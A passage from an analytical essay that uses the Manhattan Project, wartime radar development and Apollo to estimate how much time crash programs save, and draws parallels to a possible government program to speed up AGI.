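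| Plutonium | A reactor turns uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists extract | Worked, but needed a new kind of bomb |

None of these methods was close to ready. In 1940 a single laboratory instrument would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235 electromagnetically. Gaseous diffusion required a corrosion-resistant barrier with millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch, and nobody knew how to make one.

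The choice fell largely to James Conant, the chemist and Harvard president who advised Bush. Hershberg writes in *Conant & the Bomb* that in May 1942 Conant could either back one method and risk getting no bomb, or fund an all-out program costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Conant thought German scientists might be as much as a year ahead and that a delay of three months might be fatal. The German program never came close to building a bomb. A less noble reason to back every method was that scientists whose method was rejected might take their case to the public.

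His best argument, in a letter to Bush, was that the methods looked equally promising but unforeseen delays might make one six months or a year slower than another. Anyone who dropped some of them now might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes the letter as the clearest statement of why the project pursued its methods in parallel. According to Scherer, planners expected each method to cost about $100 million.

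The centrifuge's failure soon proved Conant right to worry. Many scientists had at first thought it the best hope, and it had received much of the early money for separation. In November 1941 the National Academy of Sciences (1941) named it and gaseous diffusion as the two methods that seemed "definitely adequate". A year later Westinghouse's model was still shaking itself apart in trial runs, and the project's leaders cancelled it. If the government had put all its separation money into the centrifuge after the Academy's report, it would have lost about a year.

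In the same month the leaders decided to build full-scale plants for the other three methods without waiting for pilot plants, an extreme case of overlapping stages. On December 1, 1942, Groves told DuPont to start design and construction, one day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Engineers had to freeze plant designs before the research was finished, which led to intermittent shutdowns and constant troubleshooting during trial runs.

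In October 1942, Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate of the fuel needed for a bomb was, and they said it was right to within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

### The crisis of 1944

By the spring of 1944, both the uranium and plutonium routes to a bomb were in serious trouble. No enrichment method was producing uranium rich enough, and the plutonium would not work in the bomb the Los Alamos laboratory had designed for it.

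That design was a gun, in which conventional explosives fire one piece of fuel into another so that together they exceed the critical mass, the amount needed for an explosive chain reaction. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, however, and the stray neutrons can start the reaction before the two pieces have fully met. In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor and found that it split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples made in a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. By July it was clear that a plutonium gun would not work. According to Lenfle, this left the project with no bomb design for its plutonium and no fuel for its gun design.

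The plutonium route survived because J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had kept a small group working on a backup method called implosion, in which explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it until it becomes dense enough to explode. The inward push had to be almost perfectly symmetrical, and nobody had done anything like it. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around the problem in two weeks. In case the new measurements were wrong, he also arranged the shutdown of the plutonium gun so that the staff could return to it at any time in the next month and lose no more than a month of work.

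Ord suggests that if scientists had known about the problem with plutonium at the outset, they might have given up on it, although it worked very well in the end.

The uranium route recovered by combining enrichment methods. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using thermal diffusion, which the Navy had continued to develop, to enrich uranium slightly before it went to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. Engineers then ran the processes in series, and by April 1945 they had settled on the best order, which was thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

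Lenfle uses this history to criticize the usual economic account of parallel approaches, in which managers start several methods, learn which is best and drop the rest. In 1944 the Manhattan Project's managers added a method they had rejected, combined methods that had been rivals and moved most of their scientists from one bomb design to another. The enrichment methods were easier to combine than, say, two car engines, because each one took in uranium and produced richer uranium.

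Nelson used the bomb project to illustrate the value of parallel work, but it only partly fits his condition that prototypes be cheap. The laboratory research of early 1942 met that condition, but the decision that November to build three enormous plants without prototypes did not. That decision makes sense only if time is worth far more than money, as Groves believed. In *Atomic Fission Bombs* (1945), a memorandum to the secretary of war, he wrote that planners had expected at least one of the three methods to meet insurmountable difficulties. None did, and none proved so superior that the others could safely be abandoned.

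### The arithmetic of trying several methods

Suppose that each of n methods has the same probability p of delivering in time and that the methods succeed or fail independently. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one works is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If four methods each have a 40 percent chance of success, the probability that all fail is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 87 percent. The second method raises that probability by 24 percentage points, the third by 14 and the fourth by 9. A fifth would add only 5. Economists at RAND who studied Air Force research in the 1950s likewise concluded that the benefit of adding another method falls quickly after three or four.

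The formula overestimates the chance of success when methods share a weakness. Every way of enriching uranium would have been useless if a uranium bomb needed far more fuel than anyone could make. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance that the amount needed was feasible. The chance of success with four methods then falls to 0.8 × 0.87, or about 70 percent, and no number of extra enrichment plants could raise it above 80 percent. Plutonium was a better hedge than another way to separate uranium because it didn't require separating isotopes. But the two routes were less independent than they looked, because until 1944 both fuels depended mainly on the gun design.

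Methods also compete for people and materials. If dividing the available scientists among four methods cuts each method's chance of success from 40 to 30 percent, the chance that at least one works is 76 percent instead of 87. That is still much higher than the 40 percent chance if everyone worked on a single method.

In another respect the formula is too pessimistic, because it treats each method as either a complete success or a complete failure. In the spring of 1944 every enrichment method would have counted as a failure, but the Manhattan Project produced enough uranium for a bomb by linking the methods together.

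Besides raising the chance of success, running several methods at once can bring an earlier finish, and Conant's letter allows a rough estimate of how much earlier. If all four methods would eventually work and their finishing dates fall at random within a 12-month window, a manager who picks one blindly finishes six months into the window on average. The fastest of the four finishes after an average of 2.4 months (12 ÷ 5), so running all four saves 3.6 months. With a six-month window, the saving is 1.8 months. Running methods in parallel therefore saves only a few months if they all work. The savings are large when a method fails, as the centrifuge did, and an alternative is already well advanced.

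### What the duplication saved

Having two fuels hardly changed the date of the first explosion. The plutonium bomb was ready in mid-July 1945 and the uranium bomb about three weeks later, in early August, so either route alone would apparently have produced a bomb that summer.

However, this near-tie was partly the result of good management. Ord suggests that the leaders could put more resources into whichever bomb was falling behind. If so, putting all the scientists on one route might have produced a bomb somewhat earlier. But nobody could have known which route to choose. A manager who committed everything to a plutonium gun in 1942 would have had no workable bomb design in July 1944.

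The duplication did more to increase the number of bombs. In April 1945 Groves expected the first uranium gun bomb around August 1 and the second by the end of the year. He hoped to have a plutonium bomb every ten days from late August. With uranium alone, the United States might have had one or two bombs in 1945, and military planners thought winning the war would take more than one.

Of the enrichment methods, electromagnetic separation probably saved the most time. The MAUD Committee had recommended gaseous diffusion, but the plant built for it did not start production until January 1945. In April Groves reported that only the electromagnetic plant had enriched uranium to the purity a bomb required. Without that plant the Hiroshima bomb would have come later, though it is hard to say how much later.

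### Labor, money and the overrun

Ord puts the cost of the American program at $1.83 billion in the dollars of the time, from the discovery of fission to the end of August 1945. About two-thirds of the spending went on building facilities and a third on running them. Los Alamos, the most famous part of the project, accounted for 4% of the total.

| Expense | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 60% |
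| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Aircraft and training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

The project also spent a modest 1 percent of its budget on heavy water plants, because heavy water could replace graphite in a reactor if graphite failed.

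The project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. Conditions were bad and many workers quit, so about half a million people worked on it at some point. Their labor totaled about 220,000 person-years. About two-thirds of it, like the money, went into construction.

Science took only 8 percent of the budget, but some of it was on the critical path. Los Alamos didn't freeze the implosion design until about the end of February 1945, less than five months before the test. Extra money could do little to speed up this work. Ord argues that no country could have found many more first-rate scientists during the war, whatever it paid them.

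The Congressional Research Service reports a total of $2.2 billion, nearly 15 times the original estimate of $148 million. Part of the gap is due to the two extra years that the total covers, but Ord's narrower total is still more than 12 times the estimate.

Most of the overrun seems to have come from underestimation rather than from the speed of the project. Oak Ridge took 60 percent of the money, but if the government had built nothing there and relied entirely on plutonium, the project would still have cost around $900 million, about six times the original estimate. The MAUD Committee made the same mistake. It expected a separation plant to cost £5 million, or $20 million, and by Ord's count the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times that. Early planners had to estimate the cost of a kind of factory that did not yet exist, without knowing how much fuel it would need to produce.

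### Three measures of the time saved

The project's own forecasts came from people with different information and different reasons for optimism.

| Forecast | Date | What they expected | Compared with events |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUD Committee | July 1941 | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 | Trinity came 18 months later |
| National Academy of Sciences | November 1941 | Bombs in significant quantity within three or four years | Trinity fell within the range |
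| Conant's program chiefs | May 1942 | Six bombs by July 1944 | Trinity came a year later |
| Bush | December 1942 | Possibly the first half of 1945 | Trinity missed it by two weeks |
| Groves | April 1945 | Plutonium test in early July, uranium bomb about August 1 | Both within about two weeks |

The MAUD Committee's date allowed about 29 months from July 1941, assuming that work would start promptly and meet no major unforeseen difficulty. If the 29 months are counted from Groves's appointment instead, they end in February 1945, and the Americans finished about five months late. Counting from Roosevelt's approval in January 1942 makes them about 13 months late.

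The Academy's committee did much better, though it cautioned that it could estimate the time only "very roughly". It gave a range of November 1944 to November 1945 for producing a significant quantity of bombs, which was a harder standard to meet. In *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, Groves expected to make three bombs in August and to reach five a month by November, so the project would probably have met that standard too.

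Groves's forecast is less impressive, since he made it only three months before the test. He had already given up hope of having an implosion bomb by late spring.

These forecasters were all predicting how fast a crash program could go, and the Academy's estimate explicitly assumed "all possible effort". The project saved almost no time relative to their predictions, but that comparison is evidence about the accuracy of the forecasts. It can't show how long an ordinary program would have taken.

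Other countries' bombs give a second baseline. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, or four, seven, 15 and 19 years after Hiroshima. The longer gaps reflect political choices more than the speed of the work, because they include years in which governments had not yet decided to build a bomb. Britain took seven years even though it had sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site during the war.

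The Soviet program is the most useful comparison. Soviet leaders gave it moderate support from 1943 and expanded it greatly after Hiroshima, so the major effort took about four years. The equivalent American effort took about three, a raw difference of one year.

But the Soviets knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, which removed the biggest reason to hesitate. Their spies also delivered thousands of pages, including a detailed description of the implosion bomb, and Ord reports that historians often credit espionage with saving them one to two years. Adding that time back gives a Soviet timeline of five or six years, and an American saving of two to three years.

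Two other factors complicate the comparison, with opposite effects. A uranium shortage unrelated to how the Soviets ran their program slowed them down, although uranium captured in Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Their program was also an urgent, very high-priority state project, so it shows how long another crash program took, and an ordinary program would presumably have taken longer.

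The third baseline is an argued counterfactual in which Roosevelt approves a bomb in 1942 and supplies the same money, but Groves follows normal engineering practice. He chooses one method for making fuel, tests it in a pilot plant and orders the full-scale plant only after the tests. Lenfle thinks that with more time the managers would probably have done more basic research first and that the bomb would have come years later, but he does not say how many.

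If the project had tried one method at a time, a wrong first choice, such as the centrifuge, would have delayed it by about a year. Building a pilot plant and waiting for results could easily have taken another six months to a year. Starting serious work on implosion only after the plutonium gun had failed might have added a year to the plutonium route, although it would not have delayed a uranium bomb. Some of these delays would have overlapped, and a lucky manager would have avoided the first, so one to three years seems a reasonable rough estimate of the total.

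A slower program might also have found a better method. Small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made the centrifuge work after the war, and Ord says it became about 50 times as efficient as the other separation methods. The changes needed were fairly minor and used existing engineering techniques. The wartime teams seem to have settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it. If an unhurried team had found the better design in the 1940s, it would have needed a much smaller plant, and the crash program would have saved less time.

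The Soviet comparison and the counterfactual both rest on judgment, but they give similar estimates. The Manhattan Project probably cut one to three years from the time between full commitment and the first test. That stage took 34 to 42 months, so the compression factor was about 1.3 to 2.1.

The delay before the government committed to the bomb was longer than the time the crash program later saved. Thirty-seven months passed between the discovery of fission and Roosevelt's approval in January 1942, and another eight before Groves took command. Much of this was unavoidable, since nobody had identified plutonium before 1941 and the theory of a fast-neutron bomb dated only from 1940. But the British MAUD Committee's report was available from July 1941, six months before Roosevelt approved the effort and 14 months before Groves took charge. If the committee was right that each month of delay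 would postpone the bomb by a month, the government lost roughly half a year to a year of what the crash program later gained, so Szilard's complaint about a lost year looks plausible.

The same saving of one to three years gives a compression factor of only about 1.2 to 1.5 when measured from the discovery of fission, which is the fairer starting point for a forecast about a whole field of research. Some people would credit the project with a much larger saving, because without the war governments might not have paid for a bomb until the 1950s. That could well be true, but it concerns when a government would have decided to build one.

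## Wartime radar and engineers working beside the users

Unlike the Manhattan Project, which had a single goal, British and American laboratories produced a long series of radar sets. The armed forces used each model while engineers worked on the next. AI companies release products in much the same way, although AGI writers rarely cite radar. The war sped up some parts of the work more than others, so its effects on the invention of radar, the move to short waves and the production of usable sets need separate estimates.

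### Echoes and wavelengths

A radar set sends out a burst of radio waves lasting about a millionth of a second and picks up the echoes. The delay before an echo returns gives the distance. The waves travel 328 yards in a millionth of a second, so the echo from an aircraft 1,000 yards away returns after about six millionths. The antenna sends the waves out in a beam, like a searchlight, and an operator finds the direction by turning the antenna until the echo is strongest.

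Shorter waves make a narrower beam. As a rough rule, a beam's width in radians is the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. An antenna one meter across makes a beam more than 80 degrees wide with 1.5-meter waves, which is nearly useless for aiming a gun, but a beam of about 6 degrees with 10-centimeter waves. Long-wave radar therefore needed a huge antenna to make a narrow beam, and an aircraft could not carry one.

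In the late 1930s the shortest practical wavelength for radar was about 1.5 meters, where ordinary transmitting tubes were powerful enough. According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar*, an official American account from 1945, no known generator of much shorter waves gave more than about a hundredth of the power radar required.

### Chain Home

The basic idea of radar was older than the war. A German engineer patented a radio obstacle detector for ships in 1904, and in 1925 two American physicists used radio pulses to measure the height of a reflecting layer in the upper atmosphere. In the 1930s engineers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany independently realized that pulses could also locate aircraft and ships.

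Britain developed radar quickly because it feared German bombers. In the winter of 1934–35 the radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt sent a plan for pulse radar to an Air Ministry committee chaired by Sir Henry Tizard. In a trial near Daventry in February 1935, Watson-Watt's team detected a bomber from the BBC radio signals it reflected. By the autumn they had settled the main features of a chain of coastal warning stations, later called Chain Home. By March 1938, 37 months after the trial, Royal Air Force crews were operating the first five stations, which protected the Thames estuary.

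American work went more slowly. The Naval Research Laboratory's early research on detecting aircraft was part-time and received no extra money, according to Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar*. The Navy took 59 months to go from assigning a laboratory engineer to pulse radar in January 1934 to having a practical set on the battleship New York in December 1938. The Army took about 56 months to go from designing its first pulse radar early in 1936 to running a long-range warning set in Panama in October 1940.

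Chain Home took 19 to 22 months less than the two American projects, a compression factor of 1.5 to 1.6. This comparison slightly favors the British, because their stations stood on land with enormous masts and did not have to fit on a ship or a trailer. But accepting a cumbersome long-wave system also saved time, since the alternative was to wait for something better.

By the Battle of Britain in 1940, the Royal Air Force had radar stations, reliable radio telephones for directing its fighters, and a device for identifying friendly aircraft. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy thought the telephones had contributed as much to winning the battle as all the radar.

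### The magnetron crosses the Atlantic

Years of improving long-wave sets did not produce a powerful source of short waves. US Army engineers had obtained echoes from nearby targets with microwaves, radio waves only a few centimeters long, but their transmitters were too weak. In 1934 the head of the Army's Signal Corps laboratories reported that radio detection needed a new approach. American scientists formed a Microwave Committee in July 1940, when microwave radar still looked extremely speculative.

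A research group at the University of Birmingham, working for the British Admiralty, solved the problem by developing the cavity magnetron, a tube that could produce about ten kilowatts at a wavelength of ten centimeters. In September 1940 Tizard led a mission to Washington to trade military secrets, and its members showed the magnetron to the Americans. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) calls the magnetron the cornerstone of the American radar program.

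The National Defense Research Committee, a new federal agency for weapons research by civilians, chose the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to host a microwave laboratory, called the Radiation Laboratory. It began work on November 10, 1940, with about 20 scientists and eventually employed nearly 4,000 people. In 1941 the committee became part of Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD).

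The laboratory picked up its first microwave echoes in January 1941 and tested a set in a bomber in March. By the end of June, less than eight months after the laboratory opened, the Navy had signed a production contract for a ship's radar based on its work. Even so, the armed forces received no microwave sets for operational use in 1941.

### The SCR-584, from laboratory to beachhead

The Army's SCR-584 was a trailer-mounted radar for aiming antiaircraft guns. Its beam circled slightly off-center 30 times a second. If an aircraft drifted to one side, the echo became stronger on that side of the circle, and motors turned the antenna to follow the aircraft. Operators of earlier sets had to do this by hand.

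| Date | Step | Months from start |
|---|---|---|
| November 1940 | Radiation Laboratory starts the project | 0 |
| May 1941 | Experimental set tracks an aircraft automatically | 6 |
| February 1942 | Army tests a truck-mounted prototype | 15 |
| April 1942 | Army adopts the design and orders more than 1,000 | 17 |
| May 1943 | First production model | 30 |
| February 1944 | First combat, at Anzio in Italy | 39 |

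The dates of the first production model and first combat come from FortWiki's *SCR 584*, though some accounts put the first combat in March. Either way, more time passed between the Army's order and first combat than between the start of the project and the order. Each set weighed ten tons, contained 140 tubes and cost about $100,000.

The scientists at first expected to give a manufacturer a working model and leave the rest to the factory. Guerlac, the laboratory's official historian, explained in *Radar in World War II* that very few companies had the facilities and experience to make radar, and those were already busy with other war work. Companies began sending engineers to the laboratory to learn about a set before making it, and the laboratory's researchers went with the set to the factory. In August 1943 the Army was still running approval tests on the first sets from General Electric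 and Westinghouse, according to a Signal Corps report that the InfoAge science museum has put online. Radiation Laboratory staff went to General Electric's plant to trace a fault.

### What saved the time

The British magnetron may have saved the Americans more time than anything they did themselves. The Army had recognized the need for a new approach six years earlier and still had no powerful microwave source. But few people had worked on the problem, and a well-funded American effort might have solved it much faster. It seems plausible that the magnetron saved a year or more, though nobody can check this. The exchange required few additional resources because the British had already done the research.

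Gathering the physicists in one place probably helped too. OSRD's leaders refused a suggestion to divide the Radiation Laboratory's work among several universities because they thought it would be less efficient. Radar parts had to work together, so a change to one often affected the others. But Bell Telephone Laboratories and a Canadian group also built microwave radars for aiming guns, and both were ready for the Army's comparison in the fall of 1942. The Radiation Laboratory's set won, with Bell's a close second. Without the laboratory, the Army would probably have had a somewhat worse microwave set at about the same time.

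OSRD also cut the time spent waiting for approval. It could review a project within a week, and contractors usually began work weeks or months before signing a contract.

Working with the users also saved time by revealing faults while they were still easy to fix. In the 1930s the Army stationed antiaircraft soldiers at the Signal Corps laboratories, who repeatedly warned the designers not to make the equipment too complicated. Operators of the SCR-268, the Army's earlier gun-laying radar, sat outdoors on the rotating antenna platform, where sunlight made the screens hard to read and cold hands made fine adjustments difficult. The Radiation Laboratory put the SCR-584's operators in a dark, air-conditioned trailer.

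Suppose a radar set needs four rounds of corrections. If each round takes three months through official reports but three weeks with an engineer on the spot, having the engineer there saves about nine months. These figures are invented, and no source measures this effect for a real set.

The defense of London in 1944 comes closest to measuring how much engineers helped by working beside the users. Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at the city in June, and Radiation Laboratory engineers went from battery to battery along the English coast, aligning the radars and training the crews. The automated guns shot down 10 percent of the V-1s between June 18 and July 17, and 34 percent from then until the end of August. The engineers were not the only reason for the improvement. In mid-July the British also moved the guns to the coast, where gunners could fire without hitting their own fighters,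 and the guns had new shells with a small radio device that set them off near their target.

Gross and Sampat report that military testers often misused new equipment or drew the wrong conclusions from their tests, so OSRD eventually sent scientists into the field with its devices. Liaison officers also changed jobs so often that the laboratories had to keep building new relationships.

### Starting production early

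Gross and Sampat describe radar development as mostly sequential, with only limited crash production of experimental sets. The SCR-584 radar fits that description fairly well. Lee Davenport, who helped design it, recalled in the Greenwich Sentinel that the Army told manufacturers, "Don't change a thing."

In other radar work, development and production overlapped more. The Joint Board says manufacturers often had to make major changes during production as reports came back from laboratories and battlefields. In the fall of 1940 a Navy officer ordered gun-aiming radars from Bell before the company had built a prototype, and the first ones reached the fleet in July 1941. They were much less accurate and automatic than the SCR-584, but sailors had them two and a half years earlier.

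The Army took a similar risk with the M-9, the electrical computer that aimed the guns using data from the SCR-584. It ordered 200 in November 1941, before its testers had received the prototype. About a year later Bell completed another computer, the T-15, which was about twice as accurate and found an answer two to three times as fast. But the M-9 was already in production, and the Army never adopted the T-15.

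The Navy's Mark 56 shows the opposite danger, that an ambitious system will arrive too late. In 1943 the Radiation Laboratory began designing this combined radar and gun-aiming system from scratch, intending it to be the ultimate version. The Navy gave priority to whatever equipment it could get soonest, so the Mark 56 fell behind, and production models did not reach ships until 1947. The M-9 was less advanced, but it was in use during the war.

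### How much time the war saved

Several countries had working radar sets before the war began, so the war did not speed up radar's invention. A better test of the war's effect is to compare the SCR-584 with the SCR-268, which did the same job but was developed by the Army mostly in peacetime.

| Stage | SCR-268 | SCR-584 |
|---|---|---|
| Design work begins | Early 1936 | November 1940 |
| Army test | November 1938 | February 1942 |
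| Factory production begins | 1940 | May 1943 |
| Months from start to test | About 33 | 15 |
| Months from test to production | 14 to 25 | 15 |
| Total months | About 47 to 58 | 30 |

By this comparison, the wartime program saved 17 to 28 months, a compression factor of 1.6 to 1.9. Most of the saving came before the Army test. Factories may have needed just as long to start making the wartime set, although it was more complicated and the Army wanted far more units.

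The saving is much smaller if the SCR-268's development is dated from May 1937, because the Army gave radar its first substantial funding only after a successful demonstration that month. From that date, the SCR-268 took 18 months to reach its test and 32 to 43 months to reach production, so the SCR-584 saved only 2 to 13 months. As with Szilard's complaint about the atomic bomb, much of the apparent saving may have come from prompt funding, which did not require an enormous budget.

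However, this comparison leaves out quality. The SCR-584 tracked aircraft automatically, while the SCR-268 was never accurate enough to aim guns reliably. Timed from the same starting point, an ordinary program might have taken much longer to build a set as good as the SCR-584. It also might not have had the magnetron, although the credit for that goes to the exchange with Britain.

A seventeen-month delay would have pushed the SCR-584's entry into combat from February 1944 to July 1945, two months after the war in Europe ended.

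Most of the money spent on radar went into manufacturing, where the time saving is hardest to find. OSRD had spent about $28 million on radar by April 1943, while the Army and Navy had received about $2.7 billion of radar equipment by July 1945. That spending put radar on thousands of ships and aircraft.

### Effects after the war

Wartime research also changed American industry. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, collected data on every invention OSRD funded and studied what happened afterwards in the places and technologies that received the money. They found that OSRD's work set off the growth of technology clusters around the country, increasing the number of high-tech businesses and jobs. It also shifted American invention toward the fields it had funded. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

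The program was large enough that it could plausibly have caused lasting growth in the places it funded. OSRD spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts, and the research led to nearly 8,000 inventions and 3,000 patents. Ten states received 90 percent of the spending. It's hard to separate the effect of the money from these places' existing strengths, because OSRD chose institutions that already had good people and equipment. Gross and Sampat attribute the lasting growth mainly to the advantages of having related businesses and researchers close together.

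None of this counts as schedule compression, because a radar contract could create an electronics industry in the 1950s without making a radar set available any sooner in the 1940s.

### Is radar the closer match to AI?

Wartime radar development resembles the way companies develop AI more than the atomic bomb project does, but this does not make it better evidence for an AGI crash program. The Radiation Laboratory supported work on more than 100 radar systems, and users found new uses for them, as when soldiers used the SCR-584 to trace mortar shells back to their source. AI companies likewise improve a product after release and learn from users what it is good for.

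AI companies already get the kind of user feedback that radar engineers had to travel to the front for. Millions of people use their models, including many of the researchers who build them, who use them to write code. A government program could add feedback from soldiers or intelligence officers, who may be hard for companies to reach. But if it kept its models secret, as the Manhattan Project did with its bombs, it would lose most of its users and might progress more slowly.

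A program could also save less time on each AI model than on each radar set. Cutting a year and a half from a four-year radar project is a big improvement, but AI companies often release new models only months apart. To bring AGI years closer, a program would have to speed up a whole series of models or make some of them unnecessary.

Feedback is most useful when people know what the product should do. A gun crew could see whether its radar followed the aircraft, and an engineer could fix it if it didn't. Users can report an AI model's mistakes, but their reports may not show how to build a system that matches humans at nearly everything.

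The magnetron is the more interesting precedent if AGI still needs a new idea, because it came from a small group in Birmingham rather than from years of improving long-wave sets. Bush's adviser Conant thought basic research should be done before a crisis, because scientists in wartime had to use what they already knew. A crash program that only improved current AI models might miss the new idea.

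If one company has already found the idea, a government could save time by getting it to share the idea with its rivals, as the British shared the magnetron with the Americans. Berg and Ho's estimate covers pooled chips but not pooled methods. Britain had a strong reason to share because it was at war and needed American factories, but competing AI companies would have much less reason to give away their best ideas.

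## Apollo and the purchase of time with money and fewer test flights

In February 1961, three months before President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing, a NASA working group concluded that a safe flight there would require no invention or breakthrough. Because Apollo did not have to wait for a discovery like the magnetron, it is a good test of whether money can buy time. But NASA also saved time by choosing an easier way to reach the Moon and by skipping test flights, which added risk.

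### What NASA planned before Kennedy

In May 1959 a NASA committee met to discuss what should follow Project Mercury, the program to put the first Americans in space. Its members could not agree on whether to aim for a Moon landing or only a flight around the Moon. In its long-range plan that December, NASA (1959) put crewed flight to the Moon "beyond 1970". NASA added that more money could speed up progress, mainly by making it more certain that essential engineering work would finish on time.

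In late 1960, Apollo meant a flight around the Moon in about 1970, and nobody had agreed to pay for a landing. A White House panel estimated that December that the flight would cost $8 billion and a landing another $26 billion to $38 billion. Logsdon writes in *Project Apollo*, a historical essay for NASA, that President Eisenhower replied that he was "not about to hock his jewels". Eisenhower's last budget contained no money for Apollo.

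The working group, led by NASA's George Low, was much more optimistic. NASA's *Project Apollo*, a collection of original documents, includes its report.

| Forecast | Made in | First landing | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's long-range plan | December 1959 | After 1970 | None given |
| Low's working group | February 1961 | 1968–1971 | $7 billion |
| NASA's advice to Vice President Johnson | April 1961 | 1967, with an accelerated effort | $33.7 billion for all of NASA's plans through 1970 |
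| Wernher von Braun, NASA's chief rocket designer | April 1961 | 1967 or 1968, with a crash program | None given |

The two April forecasts came after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit and Kennedy asked how the United States could win a race in space.

Low's dates are a poor baseline because his group badly underestimated the cost. The dates assumed steady spending of about $700 million a year, but Apollo eventually cost $25.8 billion, which would have taken about 37 years to spend at that rate.

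Much of Apollo's hardware was already in development when Kennedy gave his speech on May 25, 1961, so dating the program from the speech leaves out some of the slowest work. NASA had taken over the F-1, a huge rocket engine, from the Air Force, according to American Spacecraft's *Concept to Challenge*. Low's group expected the engine to be ready by the end of 1965. NASA was also developing the hydrogen-burning J-2 engine and the first Saturn rocket, which Low expected to enter service in 1964. Five F-1s and six J-2s later powered each Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon.

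### More money, and early

Congress approved the first $549 million with little opposition. NASA's budget rose by 89 percent in the first year, 101 percent in the second and 38 percent in the third, or about fivefold in all. By the end of 1965 NASA had doubled its staff to 34,300, and its contractors employed 376,700 people on its projects, up from 57,000 in 1961. Kennedy also gave Apollo the DX rating, the top priority for scarce supplies. The U.S.-China Commission now wants the same rating for AI.

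The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* breaks down the total:

| Item | Cost at the time | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets | $9.4 billion | $118 billion |
| Spacecraft | $8.1 billion | $99 billion |
| Facilities, salaries and overhead | $5.2 billion | $60.5 billion |
| Development and operations | $3.1 billion | $32 billion |
| Total | $25.8 billion | $309 billion |

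This is far more than the $98 billion in 2008 dollars that the Congressional Research Service reports. The Planetary Society includes more overhead and adjusts for inflation with a price index for aerospace projects.

Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, argues that early money let NASA solve hard problems before they could cause delays, and that most later NASA programs missed their original schedules because they lacked early money. This is plausible, but Apollo also had unusually strong political support, which could have kept it on schedule in other ways.

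Early funding allowed NASA to overlap stages of the program. It chose North American Aviation to build the main spacecraft in November 1961, a year before it settled how that spacecraft would get to the Moon. It hired Grumman to build the lander in November 1962, although no American probe made a soft landing on the Moon until June 1966. Low's group had thought engineers would need to know what the surface was like before they could design a landing system. The prominent astronomer Thomas Gold was still warning in 1966 that a lander might sink into deep dust.

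### An easier way to get there

NASA's first idea was to send one large spacecraft straight to the Moon's surface and back. This required Nova, a rocket with about eight F-1 engines, which Low's group expected to be ready in 1970. Another option was to refuel a spacecraft in Earth orbit, which would take six or seven launches of a smaller Saturn per trip.

John Houbolt, an engineer at a NASA research center in Virginia, argued for a third option, lunar orbit rendezvous. The main spacecraft stays in orbit around the Moon while a small lander takes astronauts down and brings them back. Because the return capsule and the fuel for the trip home stay in orbit, the mission weighs much less and a single Saturn V can launch it. In November 1961 Houbolt bypassed his managers and sent a nine-page letter to one of NASA's top officials, acknowledging that he might sound like a crank.

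Von Braun's team had favored refueling in Earth orbit, but in June 1962 von Braun endorsed Houbolt's plan as the most likely to succeed within the decade. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, objected that the plan left too little spare weight for extra radiation shielding. NASA made its final choice in November 1962, after more than a million hours of study by its staff and contractors.

The Saturn V first carried astronauts in December 1968, at least a year before Nova was due. Nova would probably have been late too, though more money might have sped it up. Lunar orbit rendezvous therefore seems to have saved a year or more by making the job smaller. It also created a new schedule risk, because the lander was a separate vehicle and NASA ordered it a year after the main spacecraft.

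### Testing every stage at once

George Mueller took over NASA's human spaceflight program in September 1963 and asked two experienced engineers from outside Apollo, John Disher and Del Tischler, for an independent assessment. They reported on September 28 that NASA probably could not land anyone on the Moon within the decade at acceptable risk. They expected the first attempt in late 1971, by which time the program would have cost about $24 billion. A senior official reportedly asked for the briefing material to be destroyed.

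Von Braun's engineers were used to testing rockets step by step, proving the first stage before adding working upper stages. A month after the briefing, Mueller told them to test "all-up", so that the first Saturn V would fly with every stage working and a complete spacecraft on top. He also canceled flights of the early Saturn 1 rocket. The engineers were incredulous but had no compelling counterargument.

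Logsdon calls all-up testing one of the keys to Apollo's success but does not count the flights it saved. If engineers had added one working stage at a time, the three-stage Saturn V would first have flown complete on its third launch. All-up testing therefore saved at least two flights, and more if any of the tests would have failed and needed repeating. The first two Saturn V launches were five months apart. At that pace, two extra flights would have delayed the landing from July 1969 to about May 1970.

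The landing came more than two years before the date Disher and Tischler had forecast. All-up testing was only part of the reason, since Mueller also replaced managers and brought the NASA centers working on Apollo under his direct control. But von Braun, who had been doubtful, later agreed that a 1969 landing would have been impossible without all-up testing.

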